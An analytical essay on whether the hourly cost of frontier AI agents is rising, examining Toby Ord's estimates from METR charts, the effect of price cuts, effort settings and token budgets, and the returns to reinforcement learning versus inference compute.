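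In a survey of 101 OpenAI research staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. Taken literally, this answer means that six people with agents are worth as much as ten without. If each of the six spends $2,400 a day, the agents cost $14,400, or $3,600 for each of the four people they replace. That is $450 an hour over an eight-hour day, three times the $150 wage. OpenAI's researchers may well cost that much, and the computation probably costs OpenAI less than the list price. Still, $450 an hour is far more than the few per cent of human cost that successful benchmark runs suggest.

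## How the reference model changes the measured trend in hourly cost

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Toby Ord estimated the hourly cost of tasks at each model's 50% time horizon to find out whether AI was becoming more expensive for each hour of human work it replaces. He compared models whose costs grow faster than their task lengths to Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible rather than what is practical.

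There was some reason to expect hourly cost to rise. By Ord's figures, models since GPT-2 have grown about 4,000-fold in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and they write about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. If computation per token grows in proportion to parameters, computation per task has risen about 400 million times. The time horizon rose only about 4,000-fold, from GPT-2's 2 seconds to GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, so computation per hour of human work has risen roughly 100,000-fold. But computation has also become much cheaper, and Ord acknowledged massive gains in efficiency, so whether the dollar cost per hour has risen has to be measured.

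### Sweet spots and saturation points

Ord asked METR for its spending on each model so he could plot it against release date. METR explained that this wouldn't work because it keeps running a model until performance stops improving, sometimes spending just enough to reach that plateau and sometimes many times more. Ord instead used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which shows the horizon that each of several models reaches at different levels of spending per attempt.

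Let *H* be the horizon a model reaches when it can spend *c* on each attempt. Its hourly cost is *r* = *c* / *H*, and taking logarithms gives

log H = log c − log r

Both axes of METR's chart are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. Lines further to the left represent lower hourly costs. The curve for people roughly follows one of these lines, and its lowest hourly cost is $120. The models' curves start steeper than these lines and then flatten.

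For each model, Ord drew the line of lowest hourly cost that touches the curve and called the point of contact the sweet spot. The curve's slope there is 1, so spending 1% more raises the horizon by 1%. Ord describes this as the point where diminishing returns set in, though the return on each extra dollar starts falling a little earlier. At the sweet spot, that return drops below the average return on the dollars already spent.

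Ord also marked a saturation point, where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot. From there, 10% more spending raises the horizon by 1%, and doubling spending raises it by about 7%. Ord conceded that a tenth is somewhat arbitrary but found that it roughly matched where the plateaus appeared to begin.

An invented model shows how hourly cost changes along such a curve:

| Spending per attempt | Time horizon | Hourly cost |
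|---|---|---|
| $1 | 6 minutes | $10 |
| $2 | 24 minutes | $5 |
| $4 | 60 minutes | $4 |
| $8 | 90 minutes | $5.33 |
| $16 | 108 minutes | $8.89 |
| $32 | 115 minutes | $16.70 |
| $64 | 118 minutes | $32.54 |
| $128 | 119 minutes | $64.54 |

The sweet spot is at about $4 of spending. The saturation point is at about $20 of spending, where the hourly cost is about $11. An analyst could honestly report $4, $11 or $65 an hour for this model, depending on the point chosen.

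The real curves give a similar spread. At their sweet spots, o3 cost $40 an hour, while Grok 4 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet each cost 40 cents. At or near their full horizons, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour, GPT-5 $120 and o3 $350. GPT-5 cost only about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks. Two-hour tasks are 2.7 times as long, but they raise its cost per attempt 25-fold, from about $10 to $240.

Ord found that models on the chart with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, both at their sweet spots, where the correlation was weak but clear, and at their saturation points. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that some models now cost nearly as much as people. If so, unsustainable spending on inference has driven part of METR's trend, and practical uses of AI agents will fall further behind that trend.

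Ord acknowledged that the analysis needed more models, a more representative selection, a check on OpenAI's costs, and a way to deal with sudden rises at the ends of some curves. Ord also had not plotted hourly cost against release date or fitted a trend line. The scatter plots compare cost with time horizon, so they show that models with longer horizons cost more per hour. Whether hourly costs are rising over time also depends on how the cost of reaching any given horizon is changing.

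### Three models, opposite trends

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August, and xAI released Grok 4 in July. Ord's figures give the following changes in hourly cost, depending on which models an analyst compares:

| Earlier model | Later model | At the sweet spot | At or near full horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3 | rises 100-fold | not given |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Grok 4 | no change | not given |
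| o3 | Grok 4 | falls 100-fold | falls 27-fold |
| o3 | GPT-5 | not given | falls 2.9-fold |
| Grok 4 | GPT-5 | not given | rises 9-fold |

From o3 to GPT-5, hourly cost halves about every 73 days. From Grok 4 to GPT-5, it rises ninefold in a month, an implausible rate that would multiply it more than a trillion times in a year. Both comparisons use the same chart and end with GPT-5, so they differ only in the starting model. A line fitted to all three models slopes downwards because o3 is both the oldest and by far the most expensive. Ord's upward pattern must therefore come mainly from the models with shorter horizons.

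The measured trend also depends on which model the comparison ends with. Starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, hourly cost rises a hundredfold if the comparison ends with o3 but not at all if it ends with Grok 4, which came out after o3 and has a far longer horizon than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

At least three things could explain why one model costs more per hour than another: its release date, its time horizon, and how its developer builds and prices models. Grok 4 is the only one of the three models from xAI, so a high or low price at xAI could account for any gap between it and the two OpenAI models. Comparing the OpenAI models with each other gives only one difference in cost, which isn't enough to separate the effect of release date from that of time horizon.

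If a longer horizon has no effect on hourly cost, the fall from $350 to $120 means that efficiency gains cut hourly cost by a factor of 2.9 in four months. If hourly cost instead quadruples whenever the horizon doubles, going from o3's 1.5 hours to the 2 hours that Ord used for GPT-5 should have raised it by a factor of 1.8, so efficiency gains must have cut it by a factor of 5.2. Both assumptions fit the data exactly. If efficiency gains then slowed while horizons kept doubling, hourly cost would stay fairly stable under the first assumption and rise steeply under the second.

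### Which price to use

Ord was puzzled that OpenAI's reasoning models cost so much more than models from Anthropic and xAI. According to METR's page, the costs for OpenAI's models were still estimates based on o1, a particularly expensive model, which may explain the difference. Ord thought the true costs might be several times lower and warned against relying heavily on the finding that these models cost as much as people.

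OpenAI had already cut the price of o3 on 10 June 2025, two months before GPT-5 came out. The model launched at $10 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to Neowin's *OpenAI slashes o3 price by 80%* (2025). The cut lowered these prices to $2 and $8, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) stressed that the model was still the same. Microsoft (2025), which also sells access to o3, backdated the new price to 1 June for its customers.

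If METR's estimate equaled o3's launch price, the price cut lowers the model's hourly cost at full horizon from $350 to $70, or from almost three times the cost of a person to a little over half. If the estimate was higher than the launch price, the corrected figure is below $70. The model's time horizon and token use have not changed.

Whether the trend changes depends on which models receive the correction:

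| Price correction | o3 | GPT-5 | From o3 to GPT-5 | From Grok 4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $350 | $120 | falls 2.9-fold | rises 9.2-fold |
| o3 divided by five | $70 | $120 | rises 1.7-fold | rises 9.2-fold |
| Both divided by five | $70 | $24 | falls 2.9-fold | rises 1.8-fold |

The top and bottom rows agree on the change from o3 to GPT-5 because an error in a shared price cancels out of the ratio. If METR used o1's prices for both models, the 2.9-fold fall reflects token use, and GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 for each hour of human work. The comparison with o3 is therefore more reliable than the one with Grok 4, where the price error doesn't cancel and correcting it would remove most of the ninefold rise. The middle row shows the result of updating only one price.

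Even the official price on the right day is an imperfect measure of inference cost, because list prices partly reflect business decisions. OpenAI attributed its 80% cut to o3's price to better software for running the model, in a statement that LatestLY's *OpenAI o3 model price reduced by 80%* (2025) reproduces. But Neowin points out that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had been offering nearly the same performance at a quarter of the price. An outsider can't tell how much of the cut came from lower costs and how much from a lower profit margin.

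Launch prices are reasonable for someone who wants to know what the newest capabilities cost on the day they appear, but a firm deciding whether to use AI now needs today's prices. The two can diverge quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest version of its mid-2026 model, by about 80% three weeks after launch. OpenAI cut the price of the mid-range version by 20% and did not change the price of the most powerful version. Two charts of the same models drawn a month apart could therefore show different trends, depending on which version of GPT-5.6 the analyst chose.

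Discounts for repeated text matter nearly as much. After the cut, o3 users paid $0.50 per million tokens for text the model had recently processed, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI announces 80% price drop for o3, its most powerful reasoning model* (2025). Suppose an agent reads 5 million tokens, 90% of them repeated, and writes 200,000. The attempt costs $58 at launch prices without a discount, $11.60 at the June prices, and $4.85 at the June prices with the discount, so the recorded cost of the same attempt by the same model can differ twelvefold.

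### Dollars and tokens

Counting tokens avoids the need for list prices. In an appendix, Ord looked at a similar chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025. The chart includes more models and shows tokens instead of dollars. Longer horizons still went with higher token use. The gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others was smaller in tokens than in dollars, which supports the suspicion that METR's estimated prices were too high.

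The curves of several OpenAI models also cross. With a small token budget, o1 reached longer horizons than its successors o3 and GPT-5, but with a large budget they overtook it. As a result, the cost of reaching a given horizon rose from o1 to GPT-5 for short horizons and fell for long ones. Ord had expected the later models' extra reinforcement learning to make them better at every budget.

But METR warns in the chart's caption that comparing absolute token use between models can be misleading. For example, some of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's token use was due to the interface through which METR ran it. The interface had no option for requesting several outputs at once, so the scaffold used more tokens for each action. METR raised the budget to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest it had ever used. METR drew the chart for the narrower purpose of showing that larger budgets were unlikely to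 help the models much.

Token use and cost can also change by very different amounts. Epoch AI compared the cheapest ways of answering about 27% of the questions in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Token use fell nearly ninefold, but each token cost more, so the dollar cost fell only about threefold.

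The two measures can even move in opposite directions. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, used a third as many tokens per coding task as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026). Its price per token was 2.5 times as high, and each task cost about 15% more. An analyst counting tokens would report that the cost had fallen by two-thirds. (A third of the tokens at 2.5 times the price should have cost about 17% less, so the mix of new, repeated and written text presumably changed as well.)

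Tokens are the better unit for measuring whether a developer's models have become more concise, as long as the scaffold stays the same. They can't show whether AI is affordable, because the price per token varies. Ideally, an analyst would measure the computation itself, but developers rarely publish enough about their models to allow it.

### Runs that continue past the plateau

Once a curve is flat, hourly cost depends almost entirely on when the tester stops spending. In the invented example, raising spending from $32 to $128 adds four minutes to the horizon and almost quadruples the hourly cost. METR is right to keep spending when it wants to find the height of the plateau, since overspending doesn't harm that estimate, but the total spending from those runs is useless for estimating hourly cost.

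GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how large the error can be. The model used its 32-million-token budget productively, but METR found the benefit modest beyond 5 million tokens. Its horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, so dividing the full budget by the horizon gives about 12 million tokens per hour of human work. If the horizon at 5 million tokens was only slightly shorter, the model needed about 2 million tokens per hour to get nearly the same result.

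Calculating hourly cost from total token budgets distorts the trend if budgets grow over time. The budget for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was four times METR's usual limit of about 8 million tokens. An analyst who used these budgets would find a steep rise in hourly cost even if the new model reached its plateau with as many tokens as the old one.

Ord introduced the saturation point to avoid this problem, and it largely works when the plateau is clear. But a small error in estimating the slope can still change the hourly cost considerably. At a slope of 0.1, doubling spending raises the horizon by 7% and the hourly cost by 87%. In a July review of ways to measure capability, METR (2026) notes that a score at the plateau has no clear meaning if performance never levels off.

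Some curves in Ord's chart seem to level off and then rise again at the end. METR explains that its scaffold reminds a model to submit its work when the model has nearly run out of tokens. A model that had been checking and polishing a finished solution may submit it only then. Ord concluded that such a model must have been making progress while its curve looked flat.

Suppose METR lets the invented model spend up to $64 and the reminder raises its horizon from 118 minutes to 140. The hourly cost is then $27 at the end of the curve, compared with $11 at the saturation point. If METR had set the limit at $32, the reminder would have come earlier. If the model already had its solution by then, it would have reached the same 140 minutes at about $14 an hour. The limit METR chose therefore partly determines where the final rise occurs and any hourly cost calculated from it.

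In the discussion of the Redwood Research post that distinguishes heavier spending from larger tasks, Ryan Greenblatt raised a broader objection to the curves. They show what happens when someone stops an agent early, but an agent that expected to stop early would probably work differently. GPT-5, for example, tended to leave part of its work until its budget had almost run out, so it appears to perform very poorly at low budgets. Greenblatt thought that better prompting for each budget would bring the curves closer to the near-linear shape he expects. Ord agreed that the curves don't show the best performance available at each price.

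METR makes the same distinction in its review. Stopping one long run at several points is equivalent to separate runs with different budgets only if an agent's actions depend on what has happened so far and not on what it expects. A person with a day to finish a project plans it differently from a person with a week, so stopping the second person after a day would not fairly test what can be done in a day.

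An attempt may also cost much less than its spending limit. Suppose a model can do typical two-hour tasks for $20 each but needs $240 each for a few eight-hour ones. Raising the limit to $240 lets it pass those eight-hour tasks, which might raise the fitted horizon from 1.7 hours to 2. Ord's method then divides $240 by 2 hours and gives an hourly cost of $120, even though the two-hour tasks cost $10 an hour and the eight-hour ones $30.

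This brings back the problem of rare long tasks, since a few expensive successes can determine the spending at which a curve reaches its plateau. It also means that Ord's figures for full horizons are probably too high, perhaps by a lot. The error probably distorts the trend too, because its size depends on how each model behaves on the longest tasks, how late it submits its work and how far METR let it run. There is little reason to expect these to be the same for o3 and Grok 4.

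### The end point in late 2026

The choice of end point matters as much as the choice of starting point. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis found two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, tied for first place on both its general index, which combines many benchmarks, and its coding index. But a task on the general index cost $3.26 with Astra and $7.63 with Fable 5.1, which generated almost three times as many tokens.

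These costs are per task, and the tasks don't have human times. But every model does the same tasks, so the human hours would cancel out of any ratio between two models. Starting from GPT-5.6 Sol, an analyst would find the following:

| Final model | General index | Coding index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 points higher at 1.6 times the cost | 7 points higher at 1.15 times the cost |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6 points higher at 3.7 times the cost | 7 points higher at about 1.9 times the cost |

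Both models were the best available at the time, so a rule such as "use the leading model" doesn't settle which one to use. The cost of the same improvement on the general index is either moderate or very high, depending on which one is the reference. A similar near-tie had occurred in July between two models from the same company, when Claude Opus 5 scored 61 and Claude Fable 5 scored 60. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reported that Opus 5 cost 26% less per task.

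Even fixing both models leaves room for choice. Developers now let customers choose how much effort a model makes, and the highest setting is often well into the plateau. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 scored 66 at its maximum setting, for $3.76 a task, and 65 at the next one down, for $2.72. The last point raised the cost by 38%. Anthropic had also cut its charge for rereading repeated text by 75%, which saved about $1.40 a task. Compared with Fable 5, which cost $3.14 at maximum effort, the new model's cost had changed as follows:

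| Version of Fable 5.1 | Cost per task | Change from Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum effort, old price for repeated text | $5.16 | up 64% |
| Maximum effort, new price | $3.76 | up 20% |
| One setting below maximum, new price | $2.72 | down 13% |

An analyst who always uses the maximum setting will overstate the cost of progress if developers keep adding higher settings that bring only small gains. Using the second-highest setting seems more sensible here because the two settings differ by only one point, but it wouldn't be if they differed by ten.

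The task set also affects the measured trend. Between the two September reports, dated eight days apart, the cost per task of the same model, Fable 5.1 at maximum effort, rose from $3.76 to $7.63, while its score fell from 66 to 53. Artificial Analysis had evidently moved to a harder version of its index, so combining the two reports would show the cost doubling even though the model hadn't changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculates cost per task by dividing the total bill by the number of tasks, so adding a few expensive tasks can raise the average substantially.

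Every comparison so far has used models that were at or near the frontier when they were released. Epoch AI objected that Ord's analysis also used only such models, so it couldn't show how quickly a given level of capability becomes cheaper after it is first reached. Epoch roughly estimates that this cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. That decline is compatible with rising costs at the frontier. METR quotes a study by Gundlach and colleagues which found that fixed capabilities become dramatically cheaper while the newest ones require more and more spending.

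At Epoch's rate, o3's original cost of $350 an hour would take between five and a half and eight months to fall to the human price of $120. Epoch cautions that the rate may be partly due to small, cheap models trained to imitate larger ones, which do unusually well on benchmarks. Ord predicted that practical use would lag increasingly far behind METR's trend. That would require the hourly cost of each new leading model at release to keep rising relative to human pay. Each doubling of that ratio would add about four to five months to the time a model takes to reach the human price.

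## What older reasoning models imply about the returns to inference compute

Ord's expectation of rising costs also depends on the argument that extra training no longer makes models much better. Further gains would then have to come from letting models reason for longer, which costs money every time they are used. The evidence for this argument comes mainly from charts OpenAI published for its first reasoning models, o1 and o3.

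### Two slopes on the o1 charts

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 with two charts of its score on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. One plots the score against reinforcement learning compute, the other against inference compute. Ord noted in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that both compute axes are logarithmic and cover a range of about 100x. Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

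A tenfold increase was therefore worth 30 points for inference and 16.5 for training. Ord describes the training slope as almost exactly half the inference slope. At half the slope, the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. Going from 20% to 80% takes two of them for inference, so it takes four for training, or 10,000x. If the training slope is *k* times the inference slope, the general rule is

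training increase = (inference increase)^(1/k)

Because *k* is in the exponent, the result is very sensitive to it:

| Training slope ÷ inference slope (*k*) | Training increase worth as much as 100x inference |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 28,000x |
| 0.5 (Ord's reading) | 10,000x |
| 0.55 (from the rounded scores) | 4,300x |
| 0.75 | 460x |
| 1 (training slope doubled) | 100x |

The gap between 10,000x and 4,300x doesn't matter much to Ord's argument, since both are very large. A straight line is only an approximation, because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. If each tenfold increase in compute instead multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a constant, the same rounded scores give about 11,000x. But a training method that doubled the slope would cut the 10,000x estimate to 100x, and even a precise reading of the o1 chart can't rule that out for later models.

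Ord made two further checks. The first used a longer training curve from OpenAI's launch video for o3, which showed the score on another version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold. A straight line through those points implies that going from 20% to 80% takes about 7,400 times as much reinforcement learning, which agrees well with the o1 chart. The second check compared o1 with o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning. By Ord's rule, this should be worth √10, or about three, times as much inference, and o1 did need about three times as many tokens to match o3.

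The same threefold gap separates o3 from GPT-5 on two other benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence for the rule. The gap fits the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, and Ord infers that figure from the gap itself. Later models also differ from earlier ones in other ways, and if other improvements produced part of each gap, the returns to reinforcement learning were even lower than Ord estimated.

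Developers could still improve models with little extra training compute at first because they started with almost no reinforcement learning. In Ord's example, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Once the two stages use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached equal amounts by July 2025.

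Ord then estimated how much more reinforcement learning would match the step from one GPT generation to the next, which used to take about 100x more pre-training. Older studies equate that step with roughly 1,000x more inference. This means 1,000,000x more reinforcement learning if its slope is half that of inference, or 1,000x if the slopes are equal. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. If that growth somehow continued, a thousandfold increase would take a little over four years and a millionfold increase more than eight and a half.

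### Dividing one model's gain

The o1 charts don't show how much of a reasoning model's advantage over an ordinary model comes from better reasoning and how much from longer reasoning. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the two by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ord assumed that Anthropic had built the first model from the second.

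Ord plotted the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale, and drew a line through them. Extending the line down to the older model's token count gives the score that the newer model should get without writing any more than its predecessor. The gap between that score and the older model's is the gain from training, and the rest of the improvement is the gain from longer reasoning:

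| Benchmark | Training, at equal length | Longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice AIME exams) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longer reasoning took up to 30 times as many tokens. The 92% for the practice exams is probably too high, because the older model scored near zero, where a straight line fits badly. Ord found that a curve with a floor and a ceiling gave training a larger share, though still less than half.

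Epoch AI's earlier *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared the same pair of models and split the gain roughly evenly between training and extended thinking. It measures gains by how much more pre-training compute the older model would have needed to reach the same score, and puts the total for early reasoning models at around 10x. To separate the two sources, it used Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking switched off as an intermediate step. But even in that mode the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the gain that Epoch credited to training came from longer answers.

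In Ord's figures for MATH, using 30 times as many tokens raises the score by 28 points, or about 19 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, writing two to three times as much adds 6 to 9 points. Counting those points as training raises training's share of the gain from 18% to between 34 and 44%, most of the way to an even split. The two analyses disagree more about how to separate the effects of training and longer thinking than about the models.

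The split between training and longer reasoning also depends on which is counted first. Ord counts training first, which credits it with 6 points and longer reasoning with 28. Suppose someone instead let the older model write 30 times as much and then trained it. If the older model gained nothing from the extra length because it hadn't learned to use it, training would get credit for all 34 points. If it gained 10 points, training would get credit for the other 24. Ord's chart has only one data point for the older model, so it doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. Ord's order does suit estimates of running costs, because the 28 points require extra tokens at every use, however the model learned to use them.

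The shares also depend on the maximum reasoning length compared. If the comparison stopped at three times the tokens instead of 30 times, longer reasoning would account for about 60% of the gain on MATH.

The result also depends on which models are compared. If the starting model for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already better than the October model, part of the 6 points isn't due to reinforcement learning, and Ord's conclusion becomes stronger. For OpenAI's models, Epoch compared o3 with GPT-4o but thought o3 might well be based on GPT-4.1. In that case, the measured gain from reasoning would include any improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1.

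### Epoch AI's reply

In February 2026, Epoch AI accepted much of this, agreeing that if a model can solve a task by reasoning for longer, adding inference compute is often more efficient than adding reinforcement learning. It doubted the 10,000x figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes and Ord had estimated slopes from a few points.

The complaint about the axes is the weaker one. Calculating a slope requires only relative numbers, and Ord found another version of the o1 chart with relative compute marked, which confirmed the 100x range. The small number of points is a real limitation, especially because all the training curves come from one company and one kind of exam.

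Epoch's stronger objection is that training methods have probably improved since o1 and o3. It cites a study in which one reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of another, though the study used far less compute than OpenAI did. Doubling the slope would reduce the 10,000x to 100x. A method that only cut the compute needed for every score to a tenth would shift the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope, so it would not change the 10,000x.

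The slope of the training line could plausibly change with answer length. Suppose a model's answers get longer in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100x more compute allows only 10x more steps. If 10x more steps improved performance as much as 10x more inference compute, the training line would have exactly half the slope of the inference line. Keeping answers short during training would then make the training line steeper.

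Epoch also points out that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that their predecessors couldn't do with any amount of inference. For those tasks, there is no ratio at which inference compute can replace training compute.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord expects the contribution of growing compute to AI progress to roughly halve, which is a milder forecast than the 10,000x figure might suggest. Ord predicted perhaps a small slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027. The 2026 slowdown is hard to see in Epoch's index of combined benchmark scores. By November 2026, the frontier on that index had advanced at a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. This doesn't refute Ord's argument about cost, because heavier spending on inference can also raise benchmark scores, as Ord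 expected it to do for METR's horizons.

### Cheaper capabilities, dearer frontier

In its reply, Epoch also objects that Ord's hourly costs covered only models that were among the best at release. In Epoch's FrontierMath example, the cost fell threefold in eight months. That is about 5x a year, the bottom of Epoch's range of 5 to 10x for a fixed capability. The older model, o4-mini, ran at high reasoning effort and the newer one, GPT-5.2, at low effort, so part of the saving depended on running the newer model at a lower setting.

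At the fast end of the range, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it costs $500 two years later. Epoch thinks the price decline might slow, because below some size a model probably can't have strong general abilities, however well its developer trains it.

A simple example shows how costs at the frontier can rise at the same time. Suppose that AI reaches a new level of capability each year, that each level costs ten times as much as the one below it on the same date, and that every level becomes five times cheaper each year:

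| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | $10 | $2 | $0.40 |
| Level 2 | not possible | $20 | $4 |
| Level 3 | not possible | not possible | $40 |

An analyst who follows level 1 sees costs fall fivefold a year, while one who follows the best model sees them double. If each level cost only three times as much as the one below it, frontier costs would also fall, by 40% a year. Whether frontier costs rise or fall therefore depends on how quickly developers move to harder work relative to how quickly old work gets cheaper.

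In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by about 5 to 10x a year between April 2024 and October 2025. They calculated cost by multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on the market. Over the same period, the average cost of running a benchmark, unadjusted for score, stayed flat or rose, and running SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars for some models. They attribute the difference to larger models and longer reasoning.

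How fast the price of reaching a given score falls depends heavily on the score. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell about 31x a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7x for the lowest. The rate also depends on which models are included. The 5 to 10x figure covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, and including the rest nearly halved the fall. For SWE-bench Verified, with only 19 models, the confidence interval was wide enough to include no fall in price.

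Better chips explain only a small part of these savings. Epoch's dashboard estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, against a total fall of 5 to 10x. Gundlach and colleagues used open models to estimate the contribution of better algorithms, because anyone can offer these models, which should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. After removing the effect of hardware, they got about 3x a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2026 paper that uses their estimate for GPQA Diamond, gives it as 3.22x with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75x.

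Some of the cost saved on inference moves to training. A developer can train a small model for longer than usual, or train it on a larger model's answers, and then run it cheaply. According to an older estimate quoted in the same paper, cutting inference compute by a factor of ten takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. That is still worthwhile for a model with a very large number of users.

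Later measurements in 2026 have widened the range of estimates. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13x a year. Zhu (2026) reports in *The Price of Intelligence* that this estimate tracks the cost of completing tasks since 2023 and allows for different models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu's own index fell by only about 40% a year, or 1.7x, from January 2025 to July 2026, and didn't fall at all from January to July 2026.

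Epoch's estimate tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given level, for a buyer free to switch models, while Zhu's tracks the average price per token of the models on sale, adjusted for their capability. A model that reaches the same answer in a fifth of the tokens at the same price per token is therefore a large saving in Epoch's estimate but not in Zhu's. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and couldn't establish a fall, but the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, so this isn't evidence against the 13x.

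### Agents with larger budgets

The o1 chart gives 30 points for each tenfold increase in inference, on short exam questions. Agents working on long tasks in 2026 offer a more relevant test. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and summarised their earlier work when it became too long to keep in view. In half the attempts they learned whether each answer was right. The average gains beyond the usual budget were:

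| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1.0 point |
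| HealthBench (clinical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget. It shows that TerminalBench scores aren't close to a plateau, although the gain of 1.3 points looks negligible. The budget on that benchmark rose by little more than a third, and all six models were still improving at the end.

None of these slopes is near 30 points, but they start from budgets that were already large, and returns were higher at smaller budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks. The FrontierMath result is also fragile because the test used only 12 problems, so a single problem changes the score by 8.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models learned whether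 their answers were right and 8.3 points when they didn't. The smaller gain is more relevant to customers, who usually don't have the correct answers to new questions.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared successive generations of models. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, including a set of hacking challenges, and solved them more consistently on five. They used significantly fewer tokens per solved task on only four, which didn't include FrontierMath. Epoch may have found a saving on FrontierMath because it ran the newer model at low reasoning effort, whereas McFadyen and colleagues ran every model at high effort. With 12 problems, their analysis could also have missed a moderate saving.

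AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each generation got further than the last with the same number of tokens, which counts against the idea that longer inference is the only remaining source of progress. But performance also kept rising with the logarithm of the token budget up to 100 million tokens, with no plateau, and newer models generally gained more from extra tokens than older ones did. This fits Ord's argument that much of the value of training lies in making long reasoning productive.

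The budget can therefore change the measured rate of progress. AISI estimated the 80% time horizons of models from the past year on its hacking challenges, using limits of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per task. With the larger limit, the trend was about 60% steeper and the horizon at the frontier was roughly 14 hours instead of 2. The limit grew twentyfold but the horizon only sevenfold, so the number of tokens allowed per hour of horizon nearly tripled, from 1.25 million to 3.6 million. An analyst using the larger limit would report faster progress and a higher cost for each hour of human work.

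AISI also measured the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each task, using its own tasks and METR's. This number grew roughly as human completion time raised to a power of 0.7 to 1.0. An eight-hour task would therefore need about 4.3 to 8 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, which fits Greenblatt's expectation that cost at first grows roughly in line with length. These figures are a lower bound on typical token use because they come from the most efficient success on each task.

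Other benchmarks show how much the return varies between models and tasks. In *Odysseys* (2026), a test of long web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44.5% within 100 steps and 76.5% within 200. In *DeskCraft* (2026), which tests the use of professional desktop software, Kimi K2.6 went from 17% at 25 steps to 34.3% at 100, but reached only 35.7% by step 181 and completed no more tasks after step 200.

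Raising a model's token limit is also different from observing that it used more tokens. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of very long software projects, attempts in the lowest fifth of token use for their task succeeded 11.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for those in the highest fifth. Stuck agents keep using tokens, so heavy use is partly a sign of failure, and we can't tell from this comparison whether a higher limit would have helped.

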